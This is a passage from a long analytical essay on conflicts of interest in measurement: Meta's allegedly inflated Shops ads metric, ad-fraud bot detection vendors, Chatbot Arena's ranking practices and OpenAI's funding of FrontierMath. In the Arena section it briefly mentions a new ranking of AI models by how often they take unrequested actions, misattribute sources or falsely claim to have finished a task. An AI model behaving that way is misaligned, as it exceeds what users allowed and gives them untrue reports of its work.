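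### The Meta Shops ads complaint

A former employee has accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of inflating a result by counting money that the advertiser never received. Samujjal Purkayastha was a product manager for Shops ads, which promote goods that people could buy without leaving Facebook or Instagram. He joined the team in March 2022, and Meta dismissed him in February 2025. His complaint to a London employment tribunal became public that August. AdNews' *Meta accused of inflating ‘Shops Ads’ metric* (2025) describes the complaint as an unfair dismissal case.

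According to PPC Land, an advertising news site, Purkayastha alleges that Meta included shipping fees and taxes in the sales it used to calculate ROAS for Shops ads. Meta left them out for its standard ads, as Google did for its own, and did not disclose the difference to advertisers in its dashboard. He says that Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that including fees and taxes had inflated the ROAS of Shops ads by 17% to 19%.

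Suppose a merchant spends $40 on a Shops ad that sells $100 of goods, and the customer pays another $18 in shipping and tax. The return on ad spend (ROAS) should be 100/40, or 2.5. When Meta includes the $18, it reports 118/40, or 2.95. If the merchant also spends $40 on a standard ad that sells $104 of goods, Meta reports a ROAS of 2.6. The standard ad performs better, but a merchant who trusts the dashboard will move money from it to Shops ads.

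The complaint also alleges that Meta subsidised bids for Shops ads by as much as 100%, so that a $1 bid could compete as if it were $2. Shops ads would then win more auctions and have more chances to produce sales, which might benefit merchants. But a comparison with standard ads would no longer show which kind worked better on equal terms, and the advantage of Shops ads could disappear once Meta withdrew the subsidy.

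Meta had a reason to want Shops ads to succeed. In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta's finance chief estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion. Meta could still see purchases made inside its own apps.

The product team had its own reason to prefer the higher figure. Internal reports allegedly showed that 70% to 80% of Shops ads outperformed standard ones, above the company's benchmark of 60%. Purkayastha says that without the shipping and tax, Shops ads did no better than standard ones, and the team had missed its main target. If he is right, the team, much like a customer's marketing manager, was judged by a number that overstated its success.

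These are one man's allegations against his former employer. Meta disputes his case and declined to comment to PPC Land. He applied for interim relief to get his job back before a full hearing, but the Employment Tribunal (2025) dismissed the application on 20 August 2025 in a judgment that contains no reasons. To win interim relief, he had to show that he was likely to prove that Meta dismissed him for whistleblowing, so the refusal doesn't settle how Meta calculated ROAS. A full hearing might not settle that either, because the tribunal's main task is to decide why he lost his job. As of January 2026, the tribunal's public page for the case, *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others* (2025), showed no later ruling.

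Merchants should be able to check the allegation about shipping and tax easily, because they know what they received for their goods and could compare it with the sales in Meta's reports. But this comparison would not show how many of those sales the advertising caused.

### Taking away the seller's say over its own credit

One way to protect advertisers is to choose a payment rule under which a platform can't gain by misreporting clicks. The last-click rule does this poorly because it rewards whichever platform reports the latest click. Suppose a shopper clicks an advertisement on platform A at 10:40 and another on platform B at 10:50, then buys at 11:00. B should get the credit, but A can take it by reporting its click at 10:55. If A waits until after 11:00, it gets nothing, so it has to guess when the shopper will buy. Advertisers used to have some protection because an outside firm often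 logged each click before sending the shopper on to the advertiser's page. Many systems now send the shopper there directly, for speed and privacy, so the advertiser has to trust the time the platform reports.

An, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Last-Click*, propose what they call a peer-validated mechanism, under which a platform's credit depends on when the other platforms report their clicks. Its own report counts only if it arrives before the purchase, and beyond that the timing makes no difference to its credit. The rule is simplest with two platforms whose clicks follow the same pattern. Suppose half of all clicks come more than 15 minutes before the purchase. Call those clicks early and the rest late. Each platform gets credit if the *other* platform's click was early. If both report truthfully, the four possible cases are equally likely:

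| A's click | B's click | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Both |
| Early | Late | B |
| Late | Early | A |
| Late | Late | Neither |

The rule is 75% accurate because the platform with the true last click gets credit in the first three of the four cases. Two platforms both get credit in one case and no platform does in another, so the advertiser still pays for one credit per sale on average. A platform has no reason to delay, because delaying can't increase its own credit.

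An and colleagues, one of whom works for the Chinese search company Baidu, prove that no other rule with this property is more accurate when the platforms are alike. With two such platforms, strategic delays can reduce the last-click rule's accuracy to 34%. With five, the new rule is only 46.5% accurate, but last-click's accuracy can fall below 17%. The usual benefit may be smaller than these worst cases suggest. In simulations based on click records from four real platforms, the new rule was about 4 percentage points more accurate than last-click with two identical platforms, and 30 points more accurate with five.

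The rule relies on strong assumptions. It requires that the advertiser know how long before a purchase each platform's clicks usually come, and that platforms never invent clicks, though they may delay reporting genuine ones. The basic version also assumes that the timing of clicks on one platform is independent of the timing on another. An and colleagues sketch an extension without this last assumption, which keeps the results for platforms that are alike but gives a weaker guarantee when they differ. They leave open what happens when platforms try to hurt each other. In the example, B could delay its report to make an early click look late, and A would lose its credit. B would gain nothing on that sale, but it might want to weaken a competitor.

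Huang proposes paying a publisher for a sale only if no other publisher showed the buyer the same advertisement. When several publishers choose to show it to the same person, none of them is paid, because they probably have little else of value to show that person and the advertiser doesn't need to offer much to get the space. Huang ran an experiment with randomised bids at two large publishers and used the results to simulate different payment rules. In the simulations, the proposed rule increased the advertiser's return on investment by roughly 20% to 40% compared with standard attribution. No advertiser has yet confirmed that gain by paying publishers this way, and a publisher could still earn money by being the only one to advertise to a loyal customer.

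An and colleagues' rule has the same limitation, because they assume that the last click deserves the credit. Even if a platform reported every click honestly and on time, the shoe shop would still pay for 105 sales when the advertising had produced five.

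## Advertising verification: independent checkers with customers to keep

Sometimes nobody sees an advertisement, although every calculation so far has assumed that a person did. Bots, programs that load web pages automatically, can receive the same advertisements as people. Some index pages for search engines, while others exist to earn advertising money for their operators. Advertisers can't see whether a person or a bot loaded the page, so they pay outside firms to check. The three main bot-detection vendors are DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Human Security. Unlike Facebook, they don't sell the advertising space they check.

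### Blocking a bot or discounting it

A vendor can check for bots before or after the advertiser buys a space. Before the auction ("pre-bid"), it supplies a list of suspect addresses and devices, or answers a query about one visitor. The advertiser's buying software can then decline to bid, which can stop a bot from receiving the advertisement. After the advertisement has appeared ("post-bid"), the vendor examines what loaded it and excludes any bots from the count of valid views.

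Some bots are easy to spot because they are labelled as bots in their user agent, the line of text that identifies a browser to websites. The industry keeps a list of these bots and classes their traffic, along with visits from known data centres, as general invalid traffic. Sophisticated invalid traffic is harder to detect, often because the bot imitates a human user.

DoubleVerify and IAS sell both kinds of check to advertisers and also sell tools to publishers. Human Security works mainly for the intermediaries. It supplies its pre-bid service only to the platforms that run the auctions or place the bids, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025).

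### Who pays the vendors

Most of DoubleVerify's money comes from advertisers. DoubleVerify's accounts divide its revenue like this:

| Source of revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, for evaluating space before they buy it | $328.9m | $373.1m | $427.3m |
| Advertisers, for measuring other advertisements | $198.0m | $226.9m | $249.7m |
| Platforms and publishers | $45.6m | $56.8m | $71.3m |
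| Platforms' and publishers' share of the total | 8.0% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

This arrangement is better than having the insulation company pay the surveyor. IAS also takes money from both advertisers and publishers, including $15.7 million from publishers in the first quarter of 2024.

DoubleVerify earns more when it measures more advertisements. It charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand advertisements. DoubleVerify (2026) told investors that this fee averaged 7 cents in 2025, when it measured 9.5 trillion advertisements. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from advertisers grew by 9% because it measured 11% more advertisements, although its fee fell by 2%, according to Rijo (2026), in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*. DoubleVerify generally charges for its pre-bid service only if the client buys the space, so it earns little when it advises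 a client not to buy.

DoubleVerify doesn't necessarily profit by letting bots through, because a client that avoids one space will usually spend the money on another. But a strict filter may leave only more expensive space. Suppose $12,000 buys 3 million advertisements at $4 per thousand with a lax filter, or 2 million at $6 with a strict one. At 7 cents per thousand, the vendor earns $210 with the lax filter and $140 with the strict one. That difference is trivial compared with the cost of losing a large client, since DoubleVerify's top 100 customers pay it an average of $4.5 million a year.

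A bigger worry is that a high bot rate would embarrass the client's staff who bought the campaign. Advertisers can ask for refunds when a campaign reaches many bots, but ad buyers told the Wall Street Journal that they rarely do because vendors report so few bots. DoubleVerify (2025) quotes this passage in its rebuttal of the article.

DoubleVerify has also moved beyond checking advertisements. It promises "unbiased, independent analytics" in its *2025 Annual Report*, but it now owns Scibids, whose software helps advertisers decide what to bid, and Rockerbox, which does attribution. It can therefore help choose advertisements, check them and report how well they worked. Its board includes the marketing chief of NBCUniversal's television and streaming business and the head of Audacy, an audio company, both of which sell advertising. None of this shows that DoubleVerify has skewed a result,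 but it has more to gain from good results than a firm that only counts bots.

### Three bots that nobody could mistake for people

Vendors normally have to infer which visitors are bots. Adalytics, a small firm that analyses advertising data, avoided this problem by using records supplied by bots' operators. *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, which it published on 28 March 2025, draws on more than seven years of visits to over two million websites. Bots made all of these visits, so every advertisement in the records had been shown to a bot.

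The records came from three bots, none of which was trying to earn advertising money:

- HTTP Archive records how websites work. It declares itself, operates from Google's data centres and has been on the industry's list since 2013.
- URLScan inspects websites for security threats and usually looks like an ordinary browser.
- The third belongs to a company that Adalytics doesn't name, and it also poses as a person.

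Adalytics found advertisements for thousands of organisations in the records, including the US Navy, Pfizer and IBM. Some of the code that delivered the advertisements contained the label "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which suggested that the advertiser was paying to avoid bots.

The study's error rates are all for IAS, whose publisher tool sends its classification to the visitor's browser, where the bots recorded it. The tool classed HTTP Archive as human 16% or 17% of the time (Adalytics gives both figures) and URLScan 77% of the time. The rate for HTTP Archive was higher on the Washington Post's website, where the tool classed it as human in 22 of 32 monthly visits. Classifications also varied within a single URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, during which the tool returned "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times.

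For DoubleVerify, the study gives examples of advertisements that reached bots, but no error rate. It also shows that platforms that had announced partnerships with Human Security still served advertisements to bots. These examples can't show how well the filters work because they don't include how many other advertisements the filters stopped. Adalytics acknowledges that it did not measure the scale of the problem and that a platform may ignore a vendor's correct warning.

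### DoubleVerify's reply

DoubleVerify (2025) replied ten days later, arguing mainly that an advertisement can reach a bot even when the vendor detects the bot and the advertiser doesn't pay for the impression. Industry standards require vendors to remove known bots from the count afterwards, but don't require anyone to block them beforehand. Some advertisers deliberately leave blocking off, for instance to let automated tools test their advertisements.

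DoubleVerify reviewed all 115 examples Adalytics had published. It found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of them and no longer had full records for another 10. In the remaining 43, it says, it had identified the bot every time and removed the view from the billable count. More than 90% of the examples came from URLScan, whose chief executive said that identifying itself as a bot "would defeat the purpose of the tool". The "BotAvoidance" label was the buying platform's code, and in at least one case it appeared even though the advertiser hadn't switched on DoubleVerify's filter. DoubleVerify also accused Adalytics of exaggerating the stakes by citing estimates of losses to sophisticated fraud in a study of harmless bots.

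The Media Rating Council confirms that URLScan is not on the list of declared bots. The 77% error rate therefore concerns a disguised bot, which is harder to catch than a declared one. Disguise doesn't explain the 16%, because HTTP Archive had been on the list for years. The Council also confirms that the platforms, not DoubleVerify or Human Security, decide whether to serve an advertisement, so a bot can be detected and still receive one. In one of Adalytics' own examples, from April 2023, IAS's tool correctly identified a bot on TripAdvisor's Singapore site, but the bot still received an Air New Zealand advertisement.

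DoubleVerify also does not dispute that advertisements reached bots, as Adalytics later pointed out in court (MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*). DoubleVerify says its pre-bid filter reduces advertisements to declared bots by 75% to 98%, depending on the client's settings, so 2% to 25% still get through. It says these make up less than 0.03% of all the advertisements that clients buy through automated auctions.

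It is unclear whether advertisers paid for those views. DoubleVerify removes bots from the count it gives the advertiser, but the buying platform sends the bill. If the platform bills for 10 million views and DoubleVerify counts 9.9 million as valid, DoubleVerify says the advertiser is responsible for comparing the figures and claiming the difference. Adalytics says its clients' invoices suggested they had paid for views by declared bots, but its published results leave out private data. Neither company has published invoices that would settle the question.

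The sums may be small for declared bots. At $6 per thousand, a billion advertisements cost $6 million. DoubleVerify says that declared bots and known data centres account for well under 1% of automated purchases even without its filter, so an advertiser would waste less than $60,000 on them. DoubleVerify's average fee for measuring a billion advertisements would be about $70,000, so an advertiser worried only about declared bots would do better to accept the waste. Most of the value of DoubleVerify's services therefore has to come from catching disguised fraud and checking where advertisements appear, and Adalytics tested little of that.

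The Wall Street Journal reported a test of DoubleVerify on a harder problem. A publisher that used DoubleVerify's tools compared their results with visits by URLScan and found that they had missed 21%. DoubleVerify objects that the publisher hid the test, didn't release the method and may not have checked whether DoubleVerify caught the bots later. DoubleVerify also consulted a bot-detection specialist, Antoine Vastel, who called 80% a very good result because stricter filters would reject more real people. That defence is reasonable, but 80% is well below the 99% that DoubleVerify claims for general invalid traffic. DoubleVerify added that the publisher was responsible for correcting the advertisers' bills because the publisher was its client.

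Adalytics has its own financial interest. It says that it sells analytics to advertisers and takes no research funding from publishers or advertising-technology companies. That removes one conflict, but an advertiser who loses confidence in DoubleVerify is a potential customer for Adalytics. In February 2025, Adalytics said on its website that it published research partly to attract clients. The bots in the study were still bots, but this interest may help to explain why the study emphasized declared bots so much when most of its examples involved an undeclared one.

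### What accreditation covers

DoubleVerify often cites its accreditation by the Media Rating Council, an American non-profit whose members review audits of firms that measure audiences. Accounting firms carry out the audits every year, and Adalytics says the audits can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The company seeking accreditation pays for them, as the insulation company pays its surveyor, but the council sets the standard and its members see the results.

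Auditors inspect the vendor's code, test its controls and examine live data. They check that the vendor applies the lists of declared bots and known data centres. For an accredited pre-bid service, they also check that the vendor's files and databases are accurate and available to clients.

But the audits don't examine whether a buying platform consults the vendor's list, whether it then serves the advertisement, or who pays. The Media Rating Council says it has no insight into billing. A vendor can therefore pass every test while its clients' advertisements go to bots it has correctly identified. Several proposals would introduce accreditation for AI auditors, and anyone designing it faces the same choice about whether to examine only the auditor's methods or also what happens to its findings.

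Accreditation also applies to particular products. By April 2025, the council had accredited DoubleVerify and Human Security for detecting bots before a bid, but not IAS, which planned to submit its pre-bid service for audit that year. The council also had not accredited IAS's publisher tool, the source of Adalytics' error rates, or DoubleVerify's Scibids. All three companies were accredited for detecting bots after a bid, so a buyer who checked only for the council's name could easily have assumed that the accreditation covered their other products too.

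The council discourages blocking bots before a bid unless vendors do it carefully. If a bot suddenly stops receiving advertisements, its operator can tell that it has been caught and try different disguises until one works. Removing bots from the count afterwards reveals less to the operator. This is a good reason to prefer post-bid checks for fraudsters' bots, but a weak one for bots that already declare themselves, as the council partly concedes.

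The council criticised Adalytics for misunderstanding these rules and never asking about them. But it had not tested the individual examples itself, and it encouraged the vendors to show clients, and perhaps the public, how they had classified each one. DoubleVerify did some of this in its review of the 115 examples, though it relied on records outsiders can't inspect.

### Lawsuits and new owners

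Shareholders sued DoubleVerify and two of its officers in May 2025, and the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing that July. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang allowed most of that suit to proceed.

At this stage the judge had to assume that DoubleVerify's factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Adalytics was wrong. Tushnet (2026), in *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, explains that DoubleVerify alleged that most of the disputed statements were misleading by implication rather than literally false, because the study mentioned bills for bot views and left out DoubleVerify's post-bid checks. Adalytics replied that it had written only about pre-bid services and never said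 or implied that DoubleVerify's customers paid for particular bot views. To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the study to promote its own business, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*.

The judge also declined to treat the study as protected scientific opinion, partly because Adalytics had published it on its own website rather than in a peer-reviewed journal. Researchers who depend on consulting work and self-publish their studies now have a reason to be more careful about naming vendors, and perhaps to avoid naming them at all.

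In August 2026, Nielsen, whose audience figures set the price of much American television advertising, agreed to buy DoubleVerify for about $2.15 billion. The price of $13.60 a share was 30% above the average share price over the previous 60 days (MediaPost's *Nielsen To Buy DoubleVerify For $2.15B* (2026)). Some stockholders objected that the company had not disclosed enough about the deal, but stockholders approved it on 29 October. Rijo reports that DoubleVerify expects the sale to close by the first quarter of 2027 and will then stop publishing its accounts. Outsiders will no longer be able to see how much of DoubleVerify's revenue comes from advertisers and how much from platforms and publishers.

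IAS has also been sold, to affiliates of the investment firm Novacap for $1.7 billion. A former stockholder alleges that the controlling shareholder, Vista Equity, wanted the sale to escape his insider trading claims, according to Law360's *Vista Equity Hit With Stockholder Suit Over $1.7B IAS Sale*.

A low bot rate has become a less useful sign of quality. In July 2026, the Association of National Advertisers and two partners compared ordinary advertising space with space on AI-generated pages. The AI-generated pages had less invalid traffic (0.05% against 0.32%), and their advertisements were slightly more likely to be visible on the screen. Space on them also cost more, at $7.08 per thousand impressions against $6.15. An advertiser who relied on these traffic and visibility measures would have paid more for the pages it probably wanted least.

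These figures appear in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026), which describes an attempt to look beyond such measures. BidSwitch, an exchange owned by the advertising company Criteo, earns money by passing traffic between sellers and buyers. In September 2026, it announced that Adalytics would analyse that traffic free of charge for selling platforms that asked. Adalytics will report suspicious activity to BidSwitch, which will review the findings before sending recommendations to those platforms. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms, what Adalytics will measure or what would trigger a warning. BidSwitch could lose revenue if the findings drive traffic away, and it decides which findings the platforms receive.

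## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking that depends on the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking the public which of two answers is better. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena, formerly LMArena. Like DoubleVerify, Arena doesn't sell the products it measures. But its paying customers include OpenAI, Google and other developers whose models it ranks, whereas DoubleVerify gets most of its money from advertisers, who buy the ad space it checks.

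### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the site types a request and gets two answers, marked "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied or both are bad. The site picks the models and names them only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, this means a visitor can't judge a model by its reputation.

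Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank players in sports and online games. Each AI model has a rating. If *d* is A's rating minus B's, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Suppose A's rating is 1,300 and B's is 1,200. Then *d* is 100, and A should win 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%, of their contests. If C's rating is 1,100, B should beat C 64% of the time too, and A should beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. It gives less weight to each vote on a pair that comes up often, so that common pairings don't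 dominate the result (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

Only the differences between Arena ratings matter. An advertising platform can please every advertiser by overstating every result, but if Arena added 50 points to every model's rating, no model would move up the ranking. Arena can favour one developer only at the expense of others, who then have a reason to object.

### Why the developers and the ranking need each other

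A high rank on Arena is good publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, call Arena the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models and say it has enormous sway over the media and the industry. Developers also learn from Arena what people ask for and which answers they like, and can do so before releasing a model.

Arena needs the developers because a ranking without the leading models would be of little use to people choosing between them. Free access to those models also helps attract voters to the site. By early 2024, Chiang and colleagues were offering more than 50 models for free and working with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to add their latest ones. Arena would lose much more if a large developer withdrew than if a university laboratory did.

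### Twenty-seven private models from Meta

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. A developer could test many versions, choose the one that scored best and never publish the other scores. Singh and colleagues examined this practice using data on about 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. In a sample from the first three months of 2025, they found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images.

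Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones. Cohere would benefit if Arena restricted its larger rivals, but Arena doesn't deny the private tests. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Arena said it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before the release, as it had for many other developers.

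The two sides disagree about whether Arena gave certain developers special treatment. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had room for, and that Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena also promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy didn't make this clear and that a small laboratory could easily have been entitled to the tests without knowing it.

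### What the best of several tries is worth

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, so their scores differ only by chance, with a standard error of 10 points. Each version has a 6.7% chance of scoring more than 15 points too high. The chance that none of them does is 0.933^10, or 50%. So the best score has an even chance of being more than 15 points too high, and on average it is too high by about 15.

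| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the best score | Predicted share of wins against an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 51% |
| 10 | 15 points | 52% |
| 27 | 20 points | 53% |
| 50 | 22 points | 53% |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. When a model faces opponents of similar strength, the standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena accepts.

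A user would hardly notice a 20-point difference between two models, but it can move a model several places up a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score and discard the lower one can use this noise to get a higher rank.

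Estimates of the total gain vary widely. Singh and colleagues' simulation put it at about 50 points for 20 versions, although a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for 10. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, objects that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose for the simulated scores. Arena's simulation of identical versions produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives 14 points for the same case, and somewhat less if many votes are ties, so Arena's figure is plausible.

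A gain of 50 points from 20 versions is possible only if the versions really differ or the scores are very noisy. If the versions really differ, much of the gain is genuine. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the scores have the same 10-point error as before. The best score will be about 34 points above the average version's rating, but only 7 of those points come from luck, and the rest come from voters preferring that version. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if tests help developers please voters. Still, a rival that enters only one version doesn't get the same chance to learn what voters like.

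Publishing every score would show readers that the winner was one of ten versions and how the other nine did, but the winner's score would still be too high. New votes would correct the score, because the winner is no more likely than any other model to be lucky again, but Arena would have to discard the old votes or collect many new ones. If the first 1,000 votes overrate a model by 15 points and the next 2,000 are accurate on average, the combined score is still 5 points too high. Readers also couldn't learn from the new votes how many versions the developer tried.

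Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows what most of the 27 models scored or how Meta used the results. The private tests are well documented, but it is unclear how many points Meta gained from them by luck.

### Training on the voters' questions

Developers also receive users' requests when their models take part in comparisons. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 29.7% went to 83 models with downloadable weights and 8.9% to another 41 fully open-source models. LMArena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, not 8.8%, but its figure includes both kinds of open model. The paper's estimates for the two kinds add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to count as open.

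The gaps between individual developers are larger. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible reason, but the practice also gives leading developers more data for improving their models.

Singh and colleagues tested how useful such data could be by training three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. Each copy then answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users, and another AI model compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Each copy also took MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't come from Arena.

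| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at answering questions like Arena's but did not improve on general knowledge. Arena's questions are also fairly predictable. About 7.3% of the requests Cohere received from the site in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

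LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a rating on the live site. ArenaHard's rankings closely match those from human votes, with a reported correlation of 98.6%, but the match might weaken once developers train for the test. A doubled win rate on ArenaHard therefore doesn't mean a doubled win rate on Arena. Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers use the data to gain an advantage, but they don't show that any particular developer did. Even if one did, those of its users who ask the same sorts of questions as Arena's visitors might benefit.

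### The Llama 4 that the public could not download

The clearest known distortion of the ranking came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. But the version Meta released for download was a different model, and testers soon noticed that it performed differently.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell to fifth. LMArena then tested the released version separately, and it ranked 32nd. The drop in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality, because the gaps between neighbouring models were often small.

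Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta hadn't made clear that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and promised to change its own policies. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

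Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

Voters apparently liked the experimental model's answers, so more votes might well have confirmed its high rating. A company that chose Llama 4 because of the ranking would still have got a model that voters liked much less. Arena could prevent this only by ranking the model that customers get.

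### What Arena changed

After the paper appeared, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score would carry a provisional label until the model received another 2,000 votes. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from comparisons, while Arena listed only 47 as retired. Their disappearance can also distort the ratings of the remaining models, because the formula keeps using old results even after visitors start asking different kinds of questions.

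The policy now in force, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts some of the paper's five recommendations:

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
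| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose the pairs whose results are least certain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The policy is stricter about what happened with Llama 4. A developer can offer a model on Arena shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the Arena and release versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already contained these rules.

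Arena also treats the score of any model it tested privately as preliminary until the released version has collected "enough" fresh votes. This covers more models than the 2025 promise, which applied only to developers who had tested more than 10 versions. But "enough" is vaguer than 2,000, and Arena doesn't state in the policy whether it discards the earlier votes. If it does, luck in private tests should no longer raise the final score. Developers can still find out privately which version voters prefer, and Arena gives them conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

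### From university project to $3.1 billion company

Chiang and colleagues already list Google and the investment firm a16z among the sponsors of the original research. When the researchers announced they were starting a company, LMArena said it hadn't fully worked out the business model, but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up their work. It promised the ranking would never be biased towards or against any developer.

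The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, from investors including a16z, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In September 2025, it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on users' votes. The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

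Arena's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use rather than a regular subscription, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

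Arena therefore earns more when developers buy more tests. If they pay for tests of unreleased models, a limit of three versions at a time would probably cost Arena money. This doesn't prove that money is why Arena hasn't adopted a limit, since it already allowed many private versions before it sold evaluations. There is also no evidence that a customer has bought a higher rating. Voters don't know which model they are judging, and if Arena visibly favoured Google, OpenAI, which is also a customer, would have a strong reason to complain.

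Competition between customers protects the ranking less when a rule suits all the large developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI have little reason to object to private tests that each of them can use. Universities and small companies have more reason to object, but Arena would lose less if they left. Cohere's researchers did object, and needed several months and a lot of data to make their case.

When LMArena launched the paid service, it said it would evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and offered flexible pricing to non-profit institutions and developers of open models. Arena has published the code that calculates the ratings, logs changes to its method and releases some of the votes. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation, but they can't fully reproduce the ranking without the remaining votes, or see the scores that Arena never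 published for private models.

In October 2026, Arena also began ranking models by how often they take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. It said it was taking on the role of a neutral third party that the world needs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. OpenAI is an Arena customer, but its models may rank highly because they behave better on these measures. A buyer could check whether they also do well in tests run by organisations that OpenAI doesn't pay.

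## FrontierMath and other benchmarks paid for by interested parties

Each answer on a maths test is either right or wrong, so the score doesn't depend on voters' tastes as Arena's does. FrontierMath, a benchmark made by the research institute Epoch AI, contains several hundred original problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch kept almost all the problems secret so that no model could learn the answers in training, but OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, had most of the answers.

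### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its deal with OpenAI. Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It also received the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Among the companies whose models were tested, only OpenAI could therefore study the problems in advance.

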